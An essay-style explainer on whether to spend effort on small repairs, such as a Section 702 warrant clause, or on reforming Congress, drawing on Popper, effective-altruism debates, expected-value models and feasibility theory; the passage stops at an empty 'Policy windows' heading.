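# Whether to work on small, fixable problems when larger institutional failures cannot be fixed soon

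## What is the choice between small repairs and structural reform?

People who want to improve a society have limited time and money, so they often have to choose between a modest gain they could achieve soon and a more important reform that is unlikely for years. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have each studied parts of this choice. It takes a special form when a government seeks a new power over its citizens. Someone who thinks the state is badly run and has weak checks on it, and who sees no prospect of changing that soon, still has to decide whether stopping this one power is worth the effort.

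A hypothetical American lawyer in December 2026 has concluded that Congress no longer works. She has one year to give, and a civil liberties group has asked her to spend it on a single clause in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under Section 702, intelligence agencies can require US communications and cloud companies to hand over the calls and emails of foreigners they believe are outside the country. Americans' messages to those foreigners end up in the same databases, and the FBI can search for and read the American side of an exchange without a warrant (Josh Richman, Techdirt, 2026). The clause would require the FBI to get a warrant first.

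The law's recent history supports her low opinion of Congress. Guariglia (2026), in *The 702 Ultimatum*, complained that Congress spent months postponing the expiry date in the hope of a consensus. None came, and the authority lapsed on 12 June 2026 because of what CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) called "inaction in Congress". The lapse did not stop the surveillance, because a special court had approved a one-year certification in March and the law lets collection run until a certification expires, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November the heads of US intelligence and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore and extend the authority. By 18 November nobody had settled whether the annual defence bill would include the extension, and the warrant rule was still in dispute.

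She could instead spend the year trying to reform Congress itself, for example by campaigning to change how voters elect its members or how bills reach the floor. Success would improve every later law, including surveillance laws, but she thinks there is almost no chance of that this decade.

### The terms

A **structural failure** is a defect in how an institution makes decisions or is held accountable for them, one that keeps producing particular harms. For example, the company that manages an apartment building might earn a fee for every repair visit, while the tenants have no way to dismiss it. If the lifts keep breaking, each broken lift is a harm, and the structural failure is the fee together with the tenants' inability to dismiss the company.

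A **structural reform** changes the institution itself, such as its powers, incentives or checks. The tenants would achieve one by winning the right to sack the company. **Incremental work** relieves, repairs or prevents one harm without otherwise changing the institution. A tenant who phones every morning until someone fixes the east lift is doing incremental work.

The **marginal effect** of work on a problem is the difference that one more unit of money or effort makes, given what others are already doing. The first tenant to complain about a broken lift may get it mended, but the fortieth adds almost nothing, however much the lift matters. People easily confuse marginal effect with the importance of a problem. The lawyer can agree that Congress matters more than one clause and still not know what a year of her work would add to either campaign.

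**Expected value** is the size of a gain multiplied by the probability of getting it. A tenant with a 60 percent chance of recovering a $1,000 overcharge has a claim worth $600, before costs. By this measure, a remote chance of reforming Congress can be worth more than a good chance of getting a warrant rule, if the gain from reform is large enough.

Whether a change counts as structural reform or incremental work depends on which institution the complaint is about. A warrant rule adds a check on the FBI, so someone whose complaint is about the FBI could fairly call it a small structural reform. For the lawyer, whose complaint is about Congress, the rule is incremental work because it would leave Congress unchanged.

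### Relieving, repairing and preventing

Incremental work covers activities that have little in common except their modest scale. Some relieve a harm, such as hunger. A food bank provides a meal tonight, and the meals are easy to count, but the benefit stops when the food bank closes. It can run with little government support as long as the government doesn't interfere.

Repairing a single regulation can do much more good than a food bank does for the same effort. If a school district drops a form that kept eligible families from claiming free lunches, their children can eat for as long as the new rule stands, and no volunteer has to serve them. But the gain depends on the institution that wrote the bad rule, which has to apply the new one and keep it in place.

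Blocking one power prevents a harm that has not yet happened, so the campaigners cannot count what they prevented. They have to estimate what officials would have done with the power and for how long, and whether officials will now achieve the same end another way.

An argument about one of these activities may not apply to the others. The old complaint that charity treats symptoms rather than causes has some force against food banks. It has much less force against blocking a new power, which would itself cause later harms. But donors can see relief working, an advantage that prevention lacks.

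The Section 702 campaign fits two of the categories, repair and prevention. Until June, the warrant clause was clearly a repair to a rule in force. Now that the authority has lapsed, Congress would have to grant it again, and campaigners can also try to stop that. Guariglia's slogan, "warrant requirement or bust", combines the two aims. Stopping the grant would be an unusual kind of prevention, though, because the agencies held the power until June and still collect under the March certification.

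### Attention, priority and neglect

Disputes about small-scale work often run together three claims that need very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim is that small problems deserve some attention. It requires only that some people can do more good by spending some of their time on small problems than on anything else. Hardly anyone denies this of a country with millions of possible campaigners. Even someone who wants to replace the whole economic system can agree that some people should run food banks.

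Giving small problems priority means spending the next hour or dollar on them rather than on the large failure. Deciding whether to do so requires comparing marginal effects and probabilities, and the answer can differ from person to person. A lawyer who has spent ten years on surveillance cases may do best to work on the clause, while a scholar of voting systems with the same politics may do best to decline.

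A low chance of fixing a large institutional failure this decade does not show that it should be left alone, because somebody may have to draft a reform and recruit supporters long before a legislature will consider it. Anyone who defends leaving the failure alone has to show that even this early work achieves nothing or does damage.

Both defenders and critics of the warrant campaign can conclude too much from their arguments. If defenders show that the clause would protect people, they have established that it deserves attention, but not that it should take priority. Critics who show that somebody must work on Congress have refuted only the strongest claim for small repairs, and the lawyer may still be right to work on the clause.

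### Popper on piecemeal and utopian engineering

The best-known philosophical case for limited reform comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science. He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) while teaching in New Zealand and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, considered it part of his "war effort". The book criticizes Plato, Hegel and Marx, whose ideas he saw as the roots of modern dictatorship.

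Popper distinguished two ways of trying to improve a society. The utopian engineer believes that rational action needs a final aim, so he must settle on a blueprint of the ideal society before taking any practical step. The piecemeal engineer, who may or may not have such an ideal in mind, looks for "the greatest and most urgent evils of society" and fights them. Popper thought that people alive today have a claim to help now, and he warned that a programme of total change easily becomes an excuse for postponing action until conditions improve.

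One of Popper's reasons for changing one institution at a time is that mistakes are easier to find and correct. A plan for a single institution is comparatively simple, and if it goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can adjust the plan. They can also see which change had which effect. When planners rebuild everything together, they cannot trace a bad result to its source. They also stop hearing about bad results, because a reconstruction that upsets millions of people for decades needs strong central rule, and rulers who must ignore many complaints will ignore the reasonable ones too. In a 1940 lecture reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022), Popper argued that a wholly rebuilt society would be full of mistakes, which its builders would still have to remove piecemeal.

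His other reason is that people can more easily agree to fight a known evil than to pursue an ideal society. People who suffer can say so, and others can hardly claim they would want to trade places with them. Few people, if any, can judge a design for a whole society. Campaigners against a known evil can therefore proceed by compromise, while rival utopians, who have no rational way to settle which ideal is right, end up using force.

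Popper's contrast does not separate small repairs from structural reform, which is the distinction the lawyer needs, though it is often taken as a defence of small-scale work. His examples of piecemeal plans include unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform, and each of these is a whole institution. The evils he expected people to agree on were "poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war, and disease", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, and none of those is small. He also thought the central problem of politics was how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. By his definition, both the warrant clause and a campaign to redesign Congress would count as piecemeal engineering. His argument gives her a reason to avoid plans for remaking all of American society, but she was not considering any.

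His two reasons still apply to her choice as a matter of degree, since a warrant clause is easier to reverse than a new electoral system. But both are weaker in a case like hers. Someone must have the power and the will to correct errors, and for small legal repairs that is normally the legislature. If the structural failure lies in the legislature itself, small mistakes may last as long as large ones. For months, Congress could neither renew nor amend Section 702.

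People agree more easily that hunger is an evil than that surveillance is, because hungry people know they are hungry. Richman points out that Americans whose messages the FBI has read will not know it and have very few ways of finding out, so few can report the harm as Popper relied on victims to do. The two sides also disagree about whether there is an evil to remove. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, calls reform overdue because the law has let the government evade privacy protections, while the officials who run the programme want the authority back. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, traces the difficulty to Popper's own theory. Popper let the engineer judge only whether a measure works, left the choice of aims to citizens, and denied that any fact could prove an aim right. On those terms, no piecemeal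 method can establish which evil is the most urgent.

Another objection is that Popper left out the middle ground. In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, Alexander (2024) argues that many problems are intertwined, so that solving one makes another better or worse, and that a reformer can tackle them together without rebuilding society. He pictures the possible combinations of policies as a landscape, where height represents how well a society does. A reformer who only steps uphill will stop on the nearest hilltop, even if a much higher one lies across a valley. Alexander's examples of crossing the valley are Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Attlee's government in Britain after 1945. Both followed years of upheaval, and he grants that people are harder to persuade in good times, which limits how far the examples can guide someone deciding what to do with a single year.

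The political philosopher Gerald Gaus reached a similar picture but drew a more cautious lesson from it. *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (Gaus, 2018) holds that when the justice of one institution depends on how others work, a society almost certainly faces what he calls "The Choice" between local improvements and the pursuit of the ideal. The local improvements are fairly certain and may be large, while the ideal is hard even to identify. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains that people who think alike can imagine few alternatives, and people who think differently disagree about what they are looking for. Unlike Popper, Gaus allows that a local improvement may lead away from the best outcome, but he argues for taking it because so little is known about where the best outcome lies.

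### What the choice turns on

The lawyer has to answer several further questions in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The first is how to compare a likely small gain with an unlikely large one. Effective altruists, who rank causes by how much good each extra dollar does, have long disagreed about this with advocates of systemic change. The comparison requires a probability for the large reform, so she must also ask how sure anyone can be that Congress will stay broken. If it will, she needs to know whether a repair made inside a broken system helps people or can leave them worse off. The last question is whether such repairs, over the years, bring deeper reform nearer or delay it.

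When the smaller problem is a new state power, she would have to know why one more matters if the state is already badly checked. The usual answer is that weak checks make each added power more dangerous. The value of stopping a new power depends on whether such powers outlast the reasons given for them, and on what has happened when people resisted a single expansion. She should also hear the best case against resisting powers one at a time. With those answers, she can judge when a smaller problem deserves a year of her work.

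## How can a likely small gain be compared with an unlikely large one?

The lawyer can compare her two options by expected value. For the structural reform, the relevant probability is how much her effort raises the chance that the reform happens, which can be far smaller than the overall chance.

> Value of the small project = p × g
>
> Value of working on the reform = Δp × G

Here p is the chance that the small project succeeds, and g is the gain if it does. G is the gain if the reform succeeds, and Δp ("delta p") is how much her joining would raise the reform's chance of success.

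Suppose the small project has a 60 percent chance of bringing 100 units of benefit, so its expected benefit is 60 units. Suppose also that a reformed Congress would bring 1,000,000 units. If a year of her work raises the chance of reform by 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is 100 units and she should work on Congress. If it raises the chance by only 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is 10 units and she should take the small project. The two options are equally good if her work raises the chance by about 1 in 17,000.

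She can't observe how much her own work would raise the chance of reform. One rough method is to estimate the effect of a whole campaign and divide by the number of people in it. If 100 people working for a year would together raise the chance of reform by one percentage point, each adds 1 in 10,000 on average. If the same increase takes 1,000 people, each adds 1 in 100,000. People who agree about everything else can easily differ tenfold on how many people it would take.

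The reform's likelihood matters less than how much she would change it. If a reform has a 5 percent chance of happening whether or not she joins, she has no reason to join. But working on a reform with a 1 in 1,000 chance could be an excellent use of her year if nobody else were working on it and she could double the odds.

The small project should also be valued only by what she adds, wherever other people are already working on it. The figure of 60 is right only if nothing would happen without her, which may be true of a tenant recovering an overcharge but is false of the warrant clause. If the clause would have a 55 percent chance without her and 60 percent with her, she adds five percent of 100 units, or 5, which is less than even the pessimistic figure for Congress. Comparing the whole value of a likely success with one person's small contribution to an unlikely one makes small projects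 look better than they are.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually split this estimate into scale, neglectedness and tractability. The philosopher Christopher Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, asks how much welfare the problem affects, whether it already receives so many resources that more would hardly help, and whether anyone can reasonably expect to reduce it much.

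Each of them can take a number, and the numbers multiply:

> benefit per extra person = (benefit per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra person)

"Percent solved" and "percent more effort" each appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel, as units do in a currency conversion. For a reform that either happens or doesn't, one percent of the problem solved means one percentage point of probability. With the lawyer's figures, the sum depends on how many people are already at work:

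| Factor | 100 people already working on Congress | 1,000 people already working on Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: benefit per percentage point | 10,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Tractability: points gained per 1% more effort | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neglectedness: % more effort from one more person | 1 | 0.1 |
| Benefit of one more person | 100 units | 10 units |

The last row repeats the two values found above because the three factors multiplied together equal Δp × G. They have to be multiplied because adding marks out of ten for each factor can rank a huge, hopeless problem above a middling one that people can solve. The method also fails when nobody is working on a problem, since one more person is then an infinite percentage increase. In that case, the lawyer would have to estimate Δp directly.

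Some political causes do well on all three. Freiman's example is American spending on pandemic prevention. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, preparation for the next pandemic is underfunded, and officials have clear steps to take. The government spends over $6 trillion a year, so voters will hardly notice a small shift toward prevention, and few will resist it. He is much less hopeful about reforms meant to make politicians take the long view, since short-sighted politicians would have to adopt them. The lawyer's reform has the same difficulty, because Congress would have to vote for most of it.

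### The lake, the fence and the lifeguard

Critics of effective altruism think this way of choosing is flawed from the start. They argue that effective altruists relieve symptoms and leave alone the institutions that cause them, a complaint known as the systemic-change objection or the institutional critique. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter asks what would happen if everyone influenced by Peter Singer, whose argument about a child drowning in a pond helped inspire the movement, put all their money and time into radical political change. Leiter thinks human well-being would gain far more than it does from charity. He adds that counting only what one individual contributes guarantees that the existing system will survive.

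Freiman answers with a larger version of Singer's pond. Hundreds of children are drowning in an enormous lake. The townspeople are organising to fence it off, and a volunteer can either help to build the fence or serve as a lifeguard. One more builder will make no difference, because the fence already has either more than enough builders or far too few, but one more lifeguard will save several children. Freiman concludes that a volunteer should spend every hour as a lifeguard, and that working on the fence would be wrong.

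Freiman aims the case at critics who ask donors to give at least part of their money to root causes. He thinks nobody really believes that all of it should go there. On that view, it would be wrong to free a wrongly convicted prisoner because doing so would not change the courts. Even the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen called it "grotesque" to refuse to give money to the poor on the ground that the real wrong is the system that made them poor.

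Leiter's argument depends on what would happen if everyone joined, but Freiman replies that what one person should do depends on what others are actually doing. Someone who builds the fence alone saves nobody, and someone who joins when there are already enough builders only lets a colleague rest a little longer. Freiman grants that the fence would never be built if everyone reasoned this way. But he says we would also starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon, and that is no objection to becoming one.

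The comparison with neurosurgeons has a weak point. When farmers become scarce, each additional farmer contributes more, so people who look only at their own contribution will return to farming before anyone starves. But an additional fence-builder contributes nothing when there are few others, so these people have no reason to switch to building fences, and the town can go on relying on lifeguards indefinitely.

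Freiman's reply follows Brian Berkey's *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), which argues that the critics face a dilemma. If someone's effort would help to bring about a good reform, working on it is probably the best thing that person can do, because reforms have large effects. Effective altruism already recommends such work. If the effort would be futile because too few others will join, it is unreasonable to demand it while other people have urgent needs. Neither case shows a fault in the principle of doing the most good.

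Critics could avoid the dilemma by holding that the reasons for reform remain strong however unlikely it is to succeed. Berkey finds this implausible, because it means denying that a reason to join an effort weakens as the effort becomes less likely to succeed. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he doubted that the critics could accept a principle that takes the probability of success into account. But he says effective altruists should be open to unlikely reforms with large payoffs, since they already support work against unlikely catastrophes that could destroy humanity, sometimes in preference to work that is nearly certain to help. He also acknowledges that an effort to win a fully just policy may bring a smaller improvement instead.

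He also points out that reform is slow, so it mostly helps different people than aid would help now. The lawyer's formula leaves this out. A warrant rule would protect people whose messages the FBI might search next year, while a better Congress would protect people some decades from now. She can count both groups equally, but she can't tell the first group that working to improve Congress is a gamble on their behalf.

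### The chance of making the difference

In the lake case, Freiman stipulates that an extra builder makes no difference, but a real volunteer would not know that. Suppose the finished fence would save 300 more children and a lifeguard would save three. The volunteer should then join the builders if there is more than a 1 in 100 chance that their help will decide whether the fence gets finished. Freiman says that even advocates of political action usually admit it makes no difference, but some effective altruists disagree, based on estimates of the chance that it will.

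Elections provide the best data for such comparisons. Work by the statistician Andrew Gelman implies that one extra vote in a swing state has, on average, about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If the better candidate would be worth, for illustration, $1,000 more to each of 330 million Americans, the election is worth $330 billion and the vote about $33,000. If the best charities for the global poor do 100 times as much good per dollar as money that goes to Americans, the vote is worth about $330 given to one of them. Field experiments on getting people to vote suggest that an extra vote costs a few hundred dollars. On these figures, a donor would do about as much good by funding turnout efforts as by giving to the charities, and a larger gap between the candidates would favour turnout.

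Some effective altruists go further and think that the best-chosen political spending has done more good than the top charities. The evidence is mixed. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for good causes in American domestic policy, it rarely estimated that one would do more good than the kind of charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Freiman notes that several writers defend swing-state voting as highly valuable, and he has co-written a reply to them.

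Even so, his conclusion holds in one of his own examples. Harriett is a heart surgeon who operates without charge, and a patient will die if she takes the time to vote. If her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, electing the better candidate would have to save ten million lives for her vote to match the operation. She should operate, even in a swing state. But someone who could earn $30 for charity in the same hour should vote if the vote is worth $330, so it is misleading to call both votes inconsequential.

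The lawyer can learn from these numbers that a small probability is not the same as zero, but she can't apply them directly to reforming Congress. Presidential elections recur and pollsters measure how close they are, whereas Congress has been reformed too rarely to estimate how much one more campaigner adds.

### What measurement misses

Berkey's dilemma defends the principle of doing the most good, but people may still apply that principle badly. In *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, a discussion of a 2019 paper, the philosopher Syme says that effective altruists trust what they can measure, while large social changes are known only through speculative analysis of history and politics. Effective altruists therefore risk passing over the best available work, or backing work that keeps a harmful system going. Syme also says that they ignore the whole academic field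 of social movement studies.

Syme made a rough calculation for an early draft but removed it after review because it seemed to undercut the defence of qualitative evidence. It had three inputs: how much one person can contribute to a revolution, how likely socialism is to come about and work, and how much better it would be. Syme thinks that considering these inputs makes the trade-off with malaria charities less obvious. A commenter on the post put the chance of socialism having done better than capitalism below 1 percent. If the chance were exactly 1 percent, and one person's share in bringing socialism about were one in a million, the gain would have to exceed 100 million lives to beat saving one life for certain. The calculation must also subtract the harm if the revolution goes wrong, and the commenter noted that some socialist states did colossal harm to people. For a radical reform,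 the gain, G, is therefore an average over good and bad outcomes and may be negative.

The calculation is therefore possible, but its inputs are guesses. The commenter thought an explicit guess was still better than an intuitive decision, because it exposes the assumptions and gives some protection against bias.

In *Beyond Moral Efficiency*, Federico Zuolo argues that effective altruism favours specific, measurable goals. It would hardly have supported Gandhi's campaign for Indian independence, King's for civil rights or Mandela's against apartheid, because nobody could have given them a high chance of success at the start. Yet all three succeeded and did enormous good. Zuolo concedes that the size of the potential benefit might have justified them even at long odds, and asks at what odds a person should switch from a likely small gain to an unlikely large one.

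The formula gives the break-even point but not the odds of success, and three famous examples of it cannot establish those odds either. Estimating them would require also counting the movements that looked equally promising at the start and failed. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Nicolas Côté and Steuwer, 2022) names Occupy as one that took up a great deal of time and achieved very little.

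Côté and Steuwer object more precisely to how people measure cost-effectiveness. Charity evaluators often divide what a programme has achieved by what it has cost, and expect the next dollar to do about the same. This works for bed nets but not for work whose gains come only in large steps. Côté and Steuwer imagine a farmer whose field is full of boulders, each of which takes two people to lift. She tries the first one alone and moves nothing. If she concludes that a second worker would also achieve nothing, she hires nobody and never clears the field.

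Chinese families bound their daughters' feet because other families did, and an unbound daughter would find it hard to marry. The first families to stop hurt their daughters' marriage prospects. Once enough had stopped, the pressure disappeared, and a practice that had lasted a thousand years ended within a generation. An evaluator who had measured results a year before that point would have found almost none.

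The Shapley value divides credit for a joint effort by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they might arrive. It gives each of the two farmers half the credit for moving the boulder. Calculating it requires knowing in advance how many people the job takes. That is easy to work out for a boulder, but usually nobody knows how many people it takes to change a custom or a law.

From this Côté and Steuwer conclude that a test which nearly always misses one kind of benefit cannot show that the other kind is greater. They are fairly sympathetic to caution, since up to 75 percent of the social programmes that one American group had tested showed no measurable benefit. They think it is reasonable, but not required, to prefer known odds. And a movement whose members always choose the safer bet will always promote health and income, and never liberty or justice. The lawyer's cause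 is a liberty, so she has reason to worry about this. But the worry gives her no reason to prefer Congress to the clause, because nobody can measure the gain from either very well.

### Two donors who could win together

Alexander Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, tried to find a fault in the principle itself. In his example, two donors each choose between GiveDirectly, which sends cash to extremely poor people, and a group that lobbies against immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The lobbying group achieves nothing with one gift and needs both to win, but if it wins, millions escape poverty.

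| | Second donor gives to GiveDirectly | Second donor gives to the lobbying group |
|---|---|---|
| **First donor gives to GiveDirectly** | 2 people escape poverty | 1 person escapes poverty |
| **First donor gives to the lobbying group** | 1 person escapes poverty | Millions escape poverty |

Suppose both give to GiveDirectly. If either donor switched alone, the number of people helped would fall from two to one, so each is doing the most good they can given the other's choice. But together they have missed the chance to help millions. Dietz infers that effective altruism is incomplete, and that it needs a duty held by the group as a group alongside each person's duty to do the most good. Donors could meet this group duty by "team reasoning", in which each asks what the group should do and then does their part, provided they expect the others to do theirs.

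Dietz admits he can't say whether effective altruists have ever faced such a case. He considers whether the roughly $25 million donated by members of one pledge group could have changed the 2016 American election, and notes that Hillary Clinton lost despite outspending Donald Trump by about $370 million.

Antonin Broi argues in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that this example shows the flaw in the case. A donor to a well-funded campaign expects each gift to raise the odds of success slightly, the second about as much as the first, rather than expecting one gift to do nothing and two together to win. Real donors can also talk to each other, and those who care only about results have every reason to do so. Team reasoning makes sense only for a donor who expects the others to cooperate, and such a donor will choose the better option anyway.

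Broi then changes the numbers so that two agents produce 1 unit of good if both take the direct option, 0.6 if they split, and 2 if both back the systemic option. The direct option has diminishing returns, since the first person adds 0.6 and the second only 0.4. The systemic option produces nothing until both join. Broi thinks effective altruists would miss the 2 units, not because their principle is wrong but because they work on the assumption that a cause does less good per dollar the more it has already received. On that assumption, it is always right to take the easiest gains first. This is also why the framework favors neglected causes. But if a cause has a threshold, the dollar that reaches it does the most good, and a neglected cause may be the worst place to put a small sum.

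Broi points out a limit to the objection. A law either passes or fails, so some amount of effort would be enough to pass it, but hardly anyone knows how much. Donors therefore go by the expected return, and each further dollar may well add less to the probability of success than the one before. In his 2019 account for effective altruists, *Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"*, Broi said that he did not find the objection convincing as it stood. Its force depends on how common such thresholds are, which he called a difficult question.

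Freiman accepts that Dietz's donors have a problem and offers a contract to solve it. Each donor pledges $5,000 to the lobbying group. The organiser collects the money only if pledges reach $10 million, which Freiman stipulates is enough to win the reform. If they fall short, each donor gets the $5,000 back with a $200 bonus. Donors then have reason to pledge even without a sense of collective duty. A donor who expects failure should pledge because $5,200 for GiveDirectly is better than $5,000, and a donor who sees the total nearing $10 million should pledge because the gift might complete it.

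The scheme, which the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed for public goods in general, needs 2,000 pledges, and an organiser who got 1,999 would owe just under $400,000 in bonuses. It suits a reform whose cost is known. Nobody knows what reforming Congress would cost, so the scheme can guarantee that others will contribute but not that the total will be enough. Donors who reached the target would lose their money if Congress still rejected the reform.

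### Dividing a budget

Many people feel that the sensible answer is to do some of each. Whether they are right depends on how returns change with spending.

Suppose a budget of $100 is split between x dollars for small repairs and y dollars for reform, and the total benefit is 3 ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. For each option, every doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so each dollar adds less than the one before. The last dollar spent on repairs adds about 3/x, and the last dollar spent on reform adds about 1/y. Moving money to whichever option adds more per dollar raises the total benefit, so the best split makes the two equal. This means spending three times as much on repairs as on reform, or $75 and $25, where the last dollar spent on each adds about 0.04.

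Suppose instead that repairs bring 1 unit per dollar, while the reform brings 150 units if it receives the full $100 and nothing if it receives less.

| Spent on repairs | Spent on reform | Benefit with logarithmic returns | Benefit with a threshold at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | undefined | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 15.80 | 90 |
| 75 | 25 | 16.17 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 15.65 | 50 |
| 25 | 75 | 13.97 | 25 |
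| 0 | 100 | undefined | 150 |

(A logarithm has no value at zero, so the first formula can't describe spending nothing on one side.)

With the threshold, every compromise is worse than either extreme, because money spent on reform is wasted if it falls short of the threshold. If the threshold were 60, the best plan would be to spend exactly 60 on reform and 40 on repairs. If it were 120, the best plan would be to spend nothing on reform.

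When nobody knows where the threshold lies, splitting the budget is less obviously wasteful. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to $1,000, each dollar adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of success. A reform worth 150 units then returns 0.15 units per dollar, less than repairs do. A reform worth 5,000 units returns 5 per dollar, more than repairs do. In both cases the whole budget should go to the option with the higher return. Splitting makes sense only if each further dollar adds less to the chance of success than the one before.

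The 75/25 split is also a rule for a society's total spending, which one person seldom controls. Suppose other people have already put 900 into repairs and 100 into reform, and a donor has 100 more. A dollar for repairs adds about 3/900, or 0.003, while a dollar for reform adds 1/100, or 0.01. After all 100 have gone to reform, the next dollar would still do more there, so a donor who copied the ideal split and gave 75 to repairs would do less good. Freiman's strict rule that all of a person's giving should go where it does the most good therefore fits most individuals, though it would be a bad one for a government.

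A donor whose gift is too small to reach a threshold can save until the sum is large enough, pledge with others, or enter a lottery. If a thousand people put in $1,000 each and the winner decides where the $1 million goes, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of directing a thousand times as much money. The expected amount is the same, but the winner can fund something that a $1,000 gift could not. Years of legal work are harder to pool because the lawyer can't win other lawyers' years in a lottery. She could, however, promise her own on condition that enough of them do the same.

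## How sure can anyone be that the larger failure cannot be fixed soon?

The lawyer sees almost no chance of reforming Congress this decade. She could mean that reform is impossible, that it is unlikely whatever anyone does, or that it is unlikely unless more people try. If she means the last, her forecast is no reason to leave Congress alone, and she has a reason to recruit more people.

### Impossible, unlikely and untried

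Philosophers discuss these differences under the name of feasibility. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about, which does not mean it is likely. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, imagine a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday instead of watching his daughter's hockey game. Going to the game is feasible for him, because he would get there if he tried. Someone with no medical training who attempts brain surgery, however, will probably fail however hard they try. Brennan and Southwood therefore define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success given that the person tries.

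Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns this into two measures:

> An outcome is possible if at least one available action gives it a probability above zero.
>
> Degree of feasibility = probability of the outcome, given the best available action

Only what she calls hard constraints, such as the laws of nature or the absolute limit of a budget, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints, such as entrenched institutions and culture, make it less likely, and people can wear them down over time. No hard constraint stops Congress from changing its rules, or the states from changing how they elect its members. So the lawyer can drop "impossible", but the other two beliefs are harder to tell apart. With invented figures for the next ten years:

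| Belief about reform | Chance if effort stays as it is | Chance with the best available effort |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | 0% |
| Unlikely whatever anyone does | 2% | 2.1% |
| Unlikely unless more people try | 2% | 20% |

A forecast of a 2 percent chance is consistent with either of the last two rows. If the middle row is true, most people should work on something else, but if the bottom row is true, the forecast is low partly because people believe it.

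The answer also depends on who is making the effort. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) uses the example of American healthcare. A senator who wants a better system needs only to vote for the bill, whereas a group of volunteers with day jobs has to change the minds of voters and politicians. Similarly, reforming Congress is quite feasible for Congress, so a member who calls it unrealistic resembles the father in bed. The lawyer can be right to call it unrealistic, because other people's unwillingness is a real obstacle to her.

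According to *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, the condition "if they tried" leaves out the obstacles that stop people from trying. For example, a member of the House might back reform if the party leaders could not retaliate. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, partly answers this objection by counting the chance of failure at every stage. Workers who want a raise must decide to strike, keep the strike going and then win concessions, and they can fail at each step. If a reform campaign has a 20 percent chance of getting enough people to start, a 50 percent chance of keeping them and a 20 percent chance of winning after that, its overall chance is 2 percent. The lawyer should use that figure when she compares her options, even if a member who refuses to start deserves blame. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that people use feasibility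 judgments for several purposes, including prediction and blame, and that no single definition suits them all.

### Hidden dissent

In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but sixteen months later he had fled. His opponents did not foresee this either. In December 1978 aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. The economist Timur Kuran collected these examples, along with similar ones from France in 1789 and Russia in 1917, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He argues that revolutions surprise even their leaders because of preference falsification, in which people who dislike a government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak.

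In Kuran's model, each person weighs reputation against the discomfort of pretending. Suppose reputation is worth 10 points multiplied by the share of people on the same side, and honesty is worth 6 points to someone who privately wants change. If S is the share of people who openly support change, this person gets 10 × (1 − S) for staying quiet and 10 × S + 6 for speaking out. Speaking out becomes the better choice once S passes 20 percent. Someone who values honesty at 2 points will wait until S passes 40 percent, and someone who values it at more than 10 will speak out even if no one else has.

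Now take ten members of the House who all privately want to end a rule that lets party leaders keep bills from a vote. Each will say so once a certain number of colleagues have:

| | Number of colleagues each member waits for | Members who end up speaking out |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Second group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

In the first group, one member speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. In the second group, one member is slightly bolder and waits for only one. That member speaks, which prompts the next, and so on until all ten have spoken. A lobbyist counting public positions the day before would have found no difference between the groups. Even an accurate measure of the average mood would not have predicted the result, because making the most timid member of the first group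 bolder would have raised the average but changed nothing.

Something like this has happened in Congress. Members who openly opposed a committee chair used to risk having their own bills buried. In January 1975, after the Watergate scandal had helped elect many new Democrats, House Democrats voted on their chairs by secret ballot and removed three of them.

Kuran's examples show that well-informed people can be confident and wrong, but not how often this happens. He chose revolutions that had surprised everyone and did not count the governments that looked secure and stayed in power. Gilabert observes that political history is full of both failed radical strategies and successful revolutions. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that commentators lost important things when they applied simple threshold models to the Arab Spring. A model with ten known thresholds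 explains how a sudden change could happen, but nobody has a list of thresholds for Congress.

### Policy windows

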